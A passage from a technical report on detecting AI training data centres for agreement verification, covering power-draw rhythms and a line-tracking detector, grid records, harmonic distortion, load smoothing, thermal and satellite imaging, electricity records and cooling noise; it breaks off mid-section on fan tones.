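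If the power draw of 10,000 boards rose and fell by 255 watts each, independently and at random times, most of the changes would cancel, as they do in the radio leakage of unrelated accelerators. The total would typically vary by only √10,000 × 255 W, or about 25 kW. Synchronisation makes the swing 100 times larger for 10,000 boards and about 316 times larger for 100,000.

A single chip has almost no such rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and found that the rhythm changed its power draw by only about 0.4%, or 1.5 watts out of 370. The GPU was training alone, so it never paused to exchange results with others.

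The signature therefore comes from the cluster working in sync, not from the type of chip. TPUs training a model in step should produce a similar line, while a building full of H200s answering chatbot requests might produce none. A line at the meter is evidence of the class of workload, but only weak evidence of the hardware type. It might also help distinguish an AI training site from a cryptocurrency mine, because mining machines work independently and their fluctuations should mostly cancel.

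The real swing may be larger than the model's 30%. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a GPU's power can fall close to its idle level during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI servers, puts the drop at 80% for an H100. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses a swing of 667 watts per H100, including losses in the power supply, or 6.7 MW for 10,000 of them. That is close to the maximum, and many runs have a smaller swing because they continue computing during part of the exchange.

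### Following a line that drifts

The step rate of a real training run changes over time. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Over five minutes, a changing step rate spreads the signal across many frequencies, so a test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency can miss it.

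Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It has five steps:

1. Record the building's power for five minutes and subtract the average.
2. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For each piece, calculate the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, which are 0.0625 Hz apart.
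3. Divide each strength by the median for that piece and take the logarithm. A frequency of middling strength scores 0, and one that is ten times stronger scores 2.3.
4. Choose one frequency in each piece, to make a path through the recording. Add up the scores along the path, and subtract one point for every 0.0625 Hz that the path moves between one piece and the next.
5. Find the path with the highest total and divide that total by 36. If the result is above a threshold, report training.

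In symbols, where k is the frequency chosen in piece j and L is its score, the result is

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(k, j) − Σ |change in k| ]

There are 23³⁶ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without checking them all, because at each piece it keeps only the best path so far to each of the 23 frequencies.

The penalty for moving separates a drifting line from noise. A path can still follow a bright line that moves slowly, but it gains little by jumping between peaks that are far apart. Without the penalty, the path could jump to the highest random peak in each piece, and inference would score well too. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated inference sites would exceed it. In one example, inference scored 0.73 against a threshold of about 0.91.

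### Results from simulated sites

Each test used 200 simulated five-minute recordings of a site dominated by one large training run and 200 of a site dominated by inference. Both kinds of site also had four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background, which together accounted for a tenth of the peak computing power. The detector therefore had to recognise the large run rather than any sign of training.

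The detector caught every large training run when the cadence typically wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% when it wandered by 0.8 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz. The better of two tests for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the cadence did not wander, but only 59% when it wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

The meter does not have to be very fast. It needs to take at least two readings a second, with each reading averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of a wave at frequency f by

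sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)

Averaging a 1 Hz wave over half a second leaves 64% of the signal, while averaging over a full second leaves nothing, because each reading covers one complete cycle and the highs cancel the lows. In the simulations, detection fell from 94% with half-second averaging to 32% with one-second averaging. It also fell to 33% when the meter took only one reading a second. Meters that filter out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

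Utilities already own instruments fast enough to detect the rhythm of training. In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review of how data centres behave on the grid, Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) note that phasor measurement units, which utilities use to monitor transmission lines, report 30 or 60 times a second. A record of average power every 15 minutes would not show the rhythm.

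A 1% false-alarm rate is less impressive than it sounds, since a day contains 288 five-minute windows. A site that ran only inference would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from successive windows. They compared each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run, to get the probability p that such a site would score at least as high. They then converted p into a factor

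e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplied the factors together, raising an alarm when the product passed 1,000. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.7. A window that beats all 5,000 multiplies it by 35, so two of those in a row are enough. Only three of 2,000 simulated sites without a large run set off an alarm in a day.

These error rates apply to the simulated sites. A real building may contain rhythms that the model leaves out, and an inspector would have to reset the threshold using recordings made when the site was known not to be training. An operator can also hide part of a run by making its steps irregular, though in small-scale tests this made training much less efficient.

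### Other loads with a steady beat

The method detects a persistent rhythm, whatever produces it. To see whether a more elaborate detector could do better, Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers. Two combined several measures of regularity (seven in one, eight in the other), and the third used the shape of the power curve. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. But they also labelled five other loads as training, in at least 97% of recordings:

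- a program unrelated to AI that repeated in a training-like cycle
- inference with requests arriving in waves, 0.9 times a second
- a power controller that switched at 0.4 Hz
- a program that calculated gradients but never updated the model
- a program that did everything involved in training and then discarded each update

Kimpson and colleagues designed these loads to resemble training, so the result does not show how often an inspector would encounter such loads. Large scientific simulations are probably the most realistic example of the first kind, because their processors often calculate a time step, exchange results and wait for each other, much as in training. A factory machine that repeats the same movement every second could also produce a line, but an inspector who could see inside the building would not mistake it for a data centre.

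Inference can be regular too. For example, a company that runs a model over a large collection of stored documents can process them in equal batches. Kimpson and colleagues point out that such a job, or a group of servers that only reads prompts, may have a cycle like training's. They did not measure how strong that cycle would be across thousands of chips.

Power controllers are less of a problem at a large site. The A100's power management produced a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the card's load varied. Controllers on different cards should act independently. With 10,000 cards, their combined line should therefore be 100 times weaker, relative to a synchronised training line, than it is with one card.

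Gravitational-wave researchers list the spectral lines their own equipment produces and discard any signal that matches one. An inspector could make a similar list for each building, but would need access to the hardware. A rhythm's duration may also help identify training, because the largest training runs last days to months. Other repetitive jobs can also run for a long time, so duration could rule out only some look-alikes.

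### Rhythms on the real grid

There is good evidence that large training runs make a site's power swing, though detailed records are scarce. Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large training job on H100 servers. Most of the energy in the fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, roughly matching Ko and Zhu's range. Choukse and colleagues also report that power can swing by tens of megawatts within one data centre.

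Some of these rhythms are slower than those in the simulation. Choukse and colleagues mention swings that repeat at intervals of tens of seconds, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses steps of 1 to 10 seconds. A run with a 5-second step repeats at 0.2 Hz, below the 0.3 Hz at which Kimpson and colleagues begin their search. They could search lower frequencies by using pieces longer than 16 seconds.

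Training may also produce a faster rhythm. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power phase. A meter that takes ten readings a second would miss these, but a phasor measurement unit could record the slower ones. Two linked rhythms might be more distinctive than one if other programs rarely produce both.

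Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power specialists for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. The head of a company that works on power systems for data centres told her that half of a gigawatt site's demand can disappear and return every few seconds. Another source said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks. These accounts support the claim that the power swings are large, but several of the people she quotes sell equipment to deal with them, and the article contains no measured power curves.

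The most relevant grid record comes from Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's data centres. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a year of measurements that showed power swinging at about 0.40 Hz. Engineers first took the swings for a grid stability fault, then traced them to data-centre workloads raising and lowering their demand. So a rhythm within Kimpson and colleagues' search range was strong enough for engineers to notice on a real grid. But the review does not identify the programs responsible, and the engineers' initial mistake suggests that the cause of a 0.4 Hz line is not obvious from the line alone.

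Two other cases involved power equipment. Dominion recorded an oscillation at about 14.7 Hz that lasted roughly two hours and came from an area with many data centres. The owner of one facility confirmed that its uninterruptible power supplies, which keep servers running during a power cut, had caused it. In 2017, engineers at a Meta facility found components at 49 and 71 Hz, caused by an interaction between server power supplies and the building's wiring. Ordinary data centres also use such equipment, so these signals are not specific to accelerators.

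Data centres also react to brief drops in grid voltage by switching to batteries or generators. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-centre load in Dominion's area did this after a single transmission-line fault. A sudden drop in load could therefore be a clue to the type of site, but not a very specific one. In Texas, grid operators have analysed 32 events since January 2023 in which at least 100 MW of load dropped or rode through a fault. Cryptocurrency mines were involved in 28 of them and traditional data centres in none. The largest event that did not involve computers was 818 MW and came from motor drives.

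All these records come from instruments connected to the grid at or near the site, and the rhythm would be harder to detect from much farther away. Ko and Zhu simulated a simplified version of the western North American grid with seven 1 GW data centres, together using 11.5% of its electricity. The grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, swung by up to about 0.2 Hz, partly in time with the data centres' power draw. If the effect is proportional to size, a 10 MW site would move the frequency by only about 0.0003 Hz.

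Even that may be too high, because the simulated grid was already unstable at several frequencies near 1 Hz, which amplified the swings. Choukse and colleagues cite a study of real North American grids in which most of the main oscillations died away quickly. A frequency reading at a distant wall socket would also do little to identify the building responsible.

### Distorted power in nearby homes

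Another proposed sign of data centres is harmonic distortion. Grid voltage in the United States should be a smooth 60 Hz wave. Many electronic power supplies draw current unevenly during each cycle, which adds smaller waves at multiples of 60 Hz, called harmonics. Engineers express the combined strength of the harmonics as a percentage of the main wave:

distortion = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) / V₁

Here V₁ is the strength of the 60 Hz wave, V₂ that of the wave at 120 Hz, and so on.

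In December 2024, Bloomberg published an analysis of power distortion near data centres. Bloomberg warned that poor-quality power could destroy appliances, according to an extract on RealClearInvestigations (2024). heise online's *AI energy hunger* reports that the readings came from about 770,000 Whisker Labs home sensors and covered February to October 2024. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant data-centre activity, according to Data Center Dynamics.

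That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other homes were also within 20 miles. Data centres are often built near large cities, which have many homes and many other sources of distortion.

CleanTechnica gives more informative figures by county. In the average US county, 1.7% of sensors had at least one monthly distortion reading above 8%, the threshold for bad distortion. The share was four times higher in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centres. In neighbouring Prince William County, about 6% of 1,100 sensors exceeded the threshold. That is about 66 homes, compared with about 19 at the average rate, and nearly all of the 66 were within 7 miles of significant data-centre activity.

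Utilities dispute the findings. Commonwealth Edison, which supplies the Chicago area, told Bloomberg that the sensors are inside homes and "do not directly measure harmonics on the grid", according to Tom's Hardware. This objection is reasonable because a home's own electronics can distort the voltage at its sockets, but it does not explain why distorted readings would cluster near data centres. Commonwealth Edison declined to give Bloomberg its own measurements. Dominion said it had not seen distortion as high as Whisker Labs reported and that its readings were within industry standards.

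Even if data centres are the cause, harmonics would be weak evidence of AI. The county figures do not separate AI data centres from others, and ordinary servers, motor drives and household electronics can all produce harmonics. The distortion appears at 120 Hz and above, so it does not show whether the load follows the rhythm of training.

### Smoothing that protects the grid

Operators have strong reasons, unrelated to inspectors, to remove the training rhythm. Turbines and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which they vibrate or sway, and a load that swings at one of those frequencies can damage them. Generators can also take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA.

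One of the three main ways to smooth the load is software that gives a GPU extra matrix multiplications whenever its real work pauses. When Choukse and colleagues tested this, it slowed training by less than 5%, but the extra calculations waste electricity. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software completely removed the pulses of training on a very large cluster. If so, a building meter might record almost no trace of the rhythm. However, a spectrum can reveal a rhythm too faint to see in a graph of power over time, so it would be worth running the line tracker on such a recording.

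The second way is to smooth the power in the GPU itself. NVIDIA's GB200 can limit how quickly its power changes and keep it above a chosen floor, which can be set as high as 90% of rated power. In a simulation based on the H100 power readings, a 90% floor raised energy use by 10.5%. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, so a range of at least 20% of rated power remains, which would be 20 MW on a 100 MW job. Much of that range may consist of peaks lasting around 50 milliseconds, so the swing at the training cadence could be smaller.

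The third is to store energy. Batteries or capacitors discharge while the chips compute and charge while the chips exchange results. With the power supply proposed in *EasyRider*, an 80% drop in a rack's power reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. Smoothing over that long would greatly weaken a wave that repeats every second. According to one of Malik's sources, xAI installed batteries at Colossus to reduce the strain on its turbines. Frequent charging wears batteries out, and some have needed replacement within months or weeks.

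Storage can weaken a line without making it harder to detect. If it weakens every fluctuation near 1 Hz by the same factor, it also weakens the noise from neighbouring chips, so the line stands just as far above that noise. The detector would lose the line only if it became fainter than the meter's noise or than fluctuations that bypass the storage, such as those from cooling equipment.

Grid rules may not require complete smoothing. Southern Company, a US utility, limits fluctuations from large customers to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. The example site with 10,000 boards has a wave of 1.4 MW, so it would need no smoothing to meet this limit. For 100,000 H100s, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates a wave of 24.9 MW. Reducing that to 10 MW would still leave a rhythm equal to about 8% of the site's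 power.

An inspector can sometimes get around the smoothing by moving the meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring between the batteries and the accelerators, where the swings are still present, or measuring the batteries themselves, which charge and discharge in rhythm with the training. Either is simple if the batteries serve a whole building or a row of racks, but if every rack has its own, the inspector needs a meter in every rack. Neither position helps when software or the GPU keeps the chip's power steady, so a flat reading at the building's meter cannot rule out training.

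## Heat and electricity use of whole sites

A meter on a building's power supply can reveal the repeating pattern of power use during training, but only after someone has chosen the building and got permission to install the meter. An inspector looking for an undeclared site has to work from outside. The main clues are the site's heat, its cooling equipment, and the local utility's electricity records.

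### What heat can reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW site, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, fits in a building of roughly 2,000 m². Each square metre must then lose 5 kW of heat, about five times the power of midday sunlight. If all the heat left through the roof as infrared radiation, the roof would reach about 280 °C. In practice, fans and water carry most of it away, and the roof may be no hotter than its neighbours.

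Thermal cameras record infrared radiation from surfaces, not the warm air or water vapour that carries most of the heat. A surface at temperature T, in surroundings at temperature T₀, loses

q = εσ(T⁴ − T₀⁴)

watts per square metre by radiation. The temperatures are in kelvin, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Cooling equipment at 40 °C on a 15 °C day loses at most about 150 watts per square metre this way. Even 2,000 m² of such surfaces would radiate only 3% of the site's 10 MW. A thermal image can therefore show that equipment is running, but it is a poor way to measure how much power the site uses.

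Heat can't be used to identify the computation that produced it, except possibly through its timing, and cooling systems smooth out fast changes. Power use at the simulated site with 10,000 accelerators swung by 2.55 MW about once a second. If the site's cooling system held 100 tonnes of water, each swing would change the water's temperature by only about a thousandth of a degree. Slower changes, such as a site starting up for the first time, do pass through the cooling system.

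### Cooling equipment at three sizes

The equipment that removes the heat is a better clue to the type of site. Large buildings often use chillers, which are refrigerators that cool water or another fluid. An air-cooled chiller blows the heat away with fans. A water-cooled one usually sends it to a cooling tower, which gets rid of it by evaporating water. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what an observer might see at three sizes of site:

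| Site, in H100-equivalents | Heat | Likely cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with this kind of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of those above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3%, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | Two to six air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged units: 43%, with 58% of floor space |

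At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the clue is cooling equipment too large for the building. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and they normally serve buildings much bigger than 2,000 m². The presence of a tower alone is weak evidence, because many small buildings have one. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the number of US commercial buildings at 5.9 million, so the 3% of smaller ones with towers comes to about 175,000. Most of those presumably have a small unit on the roof. The percentages also leave out factories, some of which have large cooling towers next to modest buildings.

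The mismatch disappears at 1,000 H100-equivalents, because hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same air-cooled chillers. A site with 100 H100-equivalents in a shipping container needs only the air conditioning of an ordinary shop or office.

Real sites don't always follow this pattern. The buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, use about 147 MW each, yet Epoch AI identifies the equipment beside them as air-cooled chillers. These stand in long rows, with 24 fans on each unit, and there are so many that an analyst would be unlikely to mistake the site for a hospital. Amazon's standard data centre is a more serious exception. It has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI accelerators, called Trainium, which probably puts some of these buildings above 10 MW. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips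 draw more power in the same space.

### One classifier and four missed sites

Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW depends heavily on a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, had already used an earlier kind of machine learning for the same task.

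Four misses are too few to establish a limit, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The perfect record on large sites also doesn't show that the program would find every one. If there had been 30 large sites, for example, finding them all would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold comes from a single analysis, and that someone who tried harder might find smaller sites.

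They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters greatly when a search covers millions of buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is much less optimistic about searching. It warns that even very large data centres may look too generic for an analyst to find without knowing their location, and describes automated detection as mostly conceptual for now. Both assessments could be right, because sorting a prepared set of images is much easier than scanning a whole country.

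### From fans to megawatts

Analysts usually start with a tip from another source. For example, Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. It also uses news reports, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Other sites may be missing because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and has concentrated on the United States, rather than because they are hidden.

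Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates the power of the computing equipment from the cooling:

computing power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The capacity of a unit comes from a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products, using features such as the number and diameter of the fans. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, and by the industry's usual conversion of 3 gallons per minute for every 4,396 watts, that is

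144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The agreement is unusually good. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Confusing one kind of equipment with another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a power of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

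These estimates are of capacity, not actual use, because an ordinary photograph does not show how fast the fans are turning. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists used Epoch AI's method to estimate 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published figure of 300 MW.

Images also do not show which chips are inside. When Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers the chip type from the site's owner and opening date. For example, it assumes that a Google site opened in early 2026 uses a mix of TPU v6e and v7 chips, and that a Microsoft site running by mid-2025 uses NVIDIA's B200. Even at Omaha, which Epoch AI has studied closely, the TPU types are estimates. This method relies on sales data and knowledge of the owner, which might both be unavailable for an undeclared site.

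Images taken before the roof goes on may show from the foundations where the rows of racks will stand, and an analyst could use that layout to estimate the site's capacity. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better suited to following construction than to monitoring a finished site. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations.

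### Thermal satellites

Thermal images can help show whether a finished site is running. SatVu, a British company, sells some of the sharpest available from orbit. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. The World Meteorological Organization lists HotSat-2 as launched on 30 March 2026, into an orbit 512 km high. SatVu has since released the first images from a third satellite, HotSat-3, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026).

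HotSat-1 recorded mid-wave infrared, according to ESA, at a resolution of 3.5 m. Mid-wave infrared has wavelengths of about 3 to 5 micrometres, while objects at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly at around 10. The shorter wavelengths have two advantages:

- They give a sharper image. The blur from a telescope of a given size is proportional to the wavelength, so it is 2.5 times smaller at 4 micrometres than at 10.
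- They are more sensitive to temperature. Warming a surface from 27 to 28 °C increases its radiation by about 4% at 4 micrometres, but only 1.6% at 10.

But sunlight also contains mid-wave infrared, so a daytime image mixes reflected sunlight with heat from the site. HotSat-2 passes over places near the equator at about noon and midnight. The midnight images should be much easier to interpret, because there is no reflected sunlight and roofs have had time to cool.

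At 3.5 m resolution, each pixel covers about 12 m². A 2,000 m² building fills about 160 pixels, enough to distinguish a hot row of chillers from a cool roof, but a 12-metre container fills only two or three.

SatVu's main example of a data centre is a site in Rockdale, Texas, that belongs to a bitcoin-mining company. The space news outlet Payload reports that HotSat-1 took a thermal image of the site before the satellite's camera failed. The image shows heat from cooling systems, substations and other heavily loaded equipment, according to Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025). An AI data centre also has warm cooling equipment and heavily loaded substations, so these features would not distinguish it from a bitcoin mine.

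SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that thermal images can reveal a data centre starting up days or weeks before any public announcement, and show which cooling units and substations are active. These claims are plausible, but the document is marketing and gives no error rates. SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks mid-wave infrared.

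HotSat-2's first published images are better evidence that the method can detect activity. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), the satellite photographed a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. The other two images were of an Indian refinery and an Australian gas plant. SatVu's chief executive says the satellite is designed to measure "what is operating, what's idle", and verifiers would probably use it that way. If an agreement required a known AI site to shut down, a series of images showing the site cold would support the owner's claim to have complied.

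Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres, because so much heat is hard to hide. Their argument is sound for detection, but a search for heat would also find refineries, steelworks and bitcoin mines. Operators can also make a site harder to find by building underground, generating their own electricity or releasing the heat into water. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), thermal detection of underwater sites would probably work only where the water is very shallow or calm.

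### AI data centres and other data centres

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. They think cooling may be the main visible difference, and a thermal image might also show a steadier temperature at an AI site. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret buildings, because only a few companies can make the chips and new training methods may let many small sites work together.

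Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had raised a similar objection in late 2024, that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support this reply, but it doesn't address Scher and Thiergart's objection, because an ordinary data centre also has visible construction and a capacity.

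AI chips use more power in the same space, so an AI site should have more cooling for its size, but the available figures vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten's example site gives off 5 kW per square metre. The developer of the Ajman data centre describes it as optimised for AI and lists 100 MW on a footprint of 100,000 m², or 1 kW per square metre. The two areas may not be strictly comparable, but a fivefold range is wide enough that ordinary data centres could overlap with AI ones. Scher and Thiergart's view therefore seems right for most sites, though some of the most densely packed may be exceptions.

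A data centre's age and owner can be better evidence of its purpose than its appearance. Epoch AI mostly restricts its database to data centres that began operating in 2024 or later, because newer ones are more likely to be designed for AI. If a known AI company recently opened a very large data centre, an analyst can reasonably guess that it is used for AI. The guess would be much weaker if the owner had tried to stay anonymous.

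Backup generators might help distinguish data centres from bitcoin mines. A mine that loses power loses income but has no customers waiting for a response, so it has less reason to pay for generators. Operators of AI training may also be finding less reason to pay for them. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

### Electricity records

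Electricity records measure power use much more directly than thermal images do, but an inspector needs the utility's cooperation to see them. The number of candidate sites drawing 10 MW or more is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of this size worldwide, though this was probably an undercount even then.

Bitcoin mines are the sites that most closely resemble AI data centres. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 US Bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average of 75 MW per mine could power about 75,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest mines use up to 500 MW. Metal smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run day and night. Parshall estimates that around fifty US industrial sites, excluding data centres and mines, use an average of 150 MW or more. Inspectors could visit all of these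 sites, but they could not tell from the size of the load which ones contained accelerators.

There is more disagreement about detecting smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a 100 kW load to blend in with those of millions of similar businesses, but Parshall is more optimistic, even about a site with only 16 H100s. Such a site would use about 26 kW including cooling, or 1.6 kW per chip, which is more than the usual rule of thumb. That is about as much as 20 households use, and only around 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kW.

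Parshall then narrows the search by looking at the shape of the load, using the load factor:

load factor = average power / peak power

A typical business is busy by day and quiet at night and has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that runs constantly has a load factor close to 1. Most US commercial customers already have smart meters that take readings every hour or 15 minutes, which is frequent enough to calculate load factor.

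A load factor above 0.9 in a typical month is rare among buildings that use at least 50 kW on average, but Parshall's two sources give very different rates. In a collection of real meter readings, 6 of 796 buildings exceeded 0.9, compared with only about 7.5 of 492,000 in a computer model of the US building stock. The first rate would give about 3,700 look-alikes among those 492,000 buildings. The real buildings were not a representative sample, and the model may smooth over unusual businesses, so the true number could be between these two figures or outside that range. Factories that run continuously would add more. A few thousand buildings would still be far fewer than the millions that Koopmanschap and Barten had in mind.

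Parshall's method works for a site with its own meter and assumes that data centres and bitcoin mines have already been declared to inspectors. This assumption removes the most troublesome look-alikes from the search, but inspectors still have to enter each declared mine to confirm that it is a mine.

### Measuring from the substation

An inspector may be able to use measurements from a local substation instead of the customer's own meter. Power lines called feeders run from the substation to groups of customers. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, each typically carrying around 6 MW. Utilities already have instruments at the substation end, where one measurement could cover hundreds of customers.

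When a site with 16 H100s starts up, the power on its feeder jumps by 26 kW. Parshall used measurements from the California Institute of Technology campus to see whether such a jump would stand out. On a meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW during the day, which would have hidden it. At night, a 26 kW jump would have been seven to eight times larger than the typical background variation.

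The range is impressive for such a small site, but a single jump shows only that something of about that size has switched on, which could be a large electric heater. False alarms would also be a serious problem in a national search. If each of the 200,000 feeders produced one a day, inspectors would face about six million a month. To be useful, the method would need a false-alarm rate about ten million times lower, and Parshall does not have enough data to show that this is possible.

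### What utilities and police have found

Utilities have found many hidden loads about as large as a small AI site. An appendix to Parshall's paper collects examples from around the world, but Parshall says that AI wrote the appendices, so the details need some caution. The electricity company in Sacramento, California, gave police lists of possible cannabis growers, based on whether customers' average use exceeded 3.8 kW. A utility in Chelan County, Washington, had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by March 2018, using methods that included watching for unusually high and sustained use.

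Most of the operators in these examples were stealing electricity or paying the wrong rate, which gave the utility a reason to investigate. An AI operator that paid its bills on a business account might attract no attention unless a regulator asked the utility to look for AI sites.

Engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, cut off the internet in two villages without warning, and the load on the grid fell by 3.2 MW, equivalent to about 900 cryptocurrency mining machines. Mining machines need a connection to receive new work, so the drop was much better evidence of mining than the high load had been. If an AI site were disconnected, a public chatbot service would lose its users' requests, while a training run with its data stored on site could continue. An inspector could therefore learn something about the workload from the response, but would need the power to disconnect the site.

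Police have mistaken the heat from a bitcoin mine for a sign of a cannabis farm. In 2021, a police drone detected a large source of heat above a unit on an industrial estate in Sandwell, England. According to Fortune's *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm* (2021), officers had also noticed ventilation ducts, a lot of wiring and visitors at odd hours, and expected to find cannabis. They found a bitcoin mine that was stealing electricity. The Independent's *Cryptocurrency ‘mine’ found stealing electricity in West Midlands* quotes police describing the heat as one of the "classic cannabis factory signs". Grow lamps and mining machines can heat a roof equally well, and a rack of accelerators could have misled the same officers.

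Even inspecting the equipment inside a site does not always establish what it was used for. In July 2021, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had seized almost 5,000 computers from what it called the country's largest underground cryptocurrency farm, in a former warehouse in Vinnytsia. Many of the machines were games consoles. A week later, a lawyer said the machines belonged to a technology company and the accusations were groundless, according to Kyiv Post's *Tech company suffers $1 million in losses after SBU raid*. A source in the security service then said the operators had been using 3,800 PlayStation 4 consoles to run automated players in a football video game, according to ForkLog's *SBU-discovered data centre in Vinnytsia ran bot-boosting, not mining*.

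## Sound from cooling equipment, on land and under water

The cooling equipment that gives away a large site in satellite images also makes noise, which an inspector can record from outside the fence without help from the operator or the electricity company. Data centres have several other sources of sound too, and Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, review most of them:

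| Source | Sound |
|---|---|
| Server fans | A roar of about 85–95 dB(A) in the aisles of an air-cooled hall |
| Outdoor fans on chillers and cooling towers | Steady tones and a broad rushing noise, strongest between about 63 and 250 Hz |
| Pumps | A low rumble, mostly without clear tones |
| Transformers | A hum at twice the grid's frequency (120 Hz in North America), with harmonics |
| Backup generators | Loud engine noise during tests and power cuts |
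| Coils and capacitors on the cards | A faint whine |

For sound in air, 0 dB is roughly the quietest sound a person can hear. The unit dB(A) adjusts a reading for the sensitivity of the human ear, so it gives little weight to low frequencies.

A large fan is too heavy to change speed once a second, so its sound cannot follow the training cadence. A transformer's hum might, because some of it comes from magnetic forces in the windings, which grow with the square of the current. If a site's current fell by a quarter during each exchange of results, those forces would fall by almost half. Most of the hum, however, comes from the iron core, which stretches and shrinks slightly in each AC cycle whatever the load. Nobody appears to have recorded a transformer at a training site to find out whether this steadier hum hides the change.

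### What a fan's tone reveals

Each blade of a fan makes a small pulse of pressure as it passes a fixed point, such as a strut. The pulses form a tone with a frequency of

f = number of blades × revolutions per minute / 60

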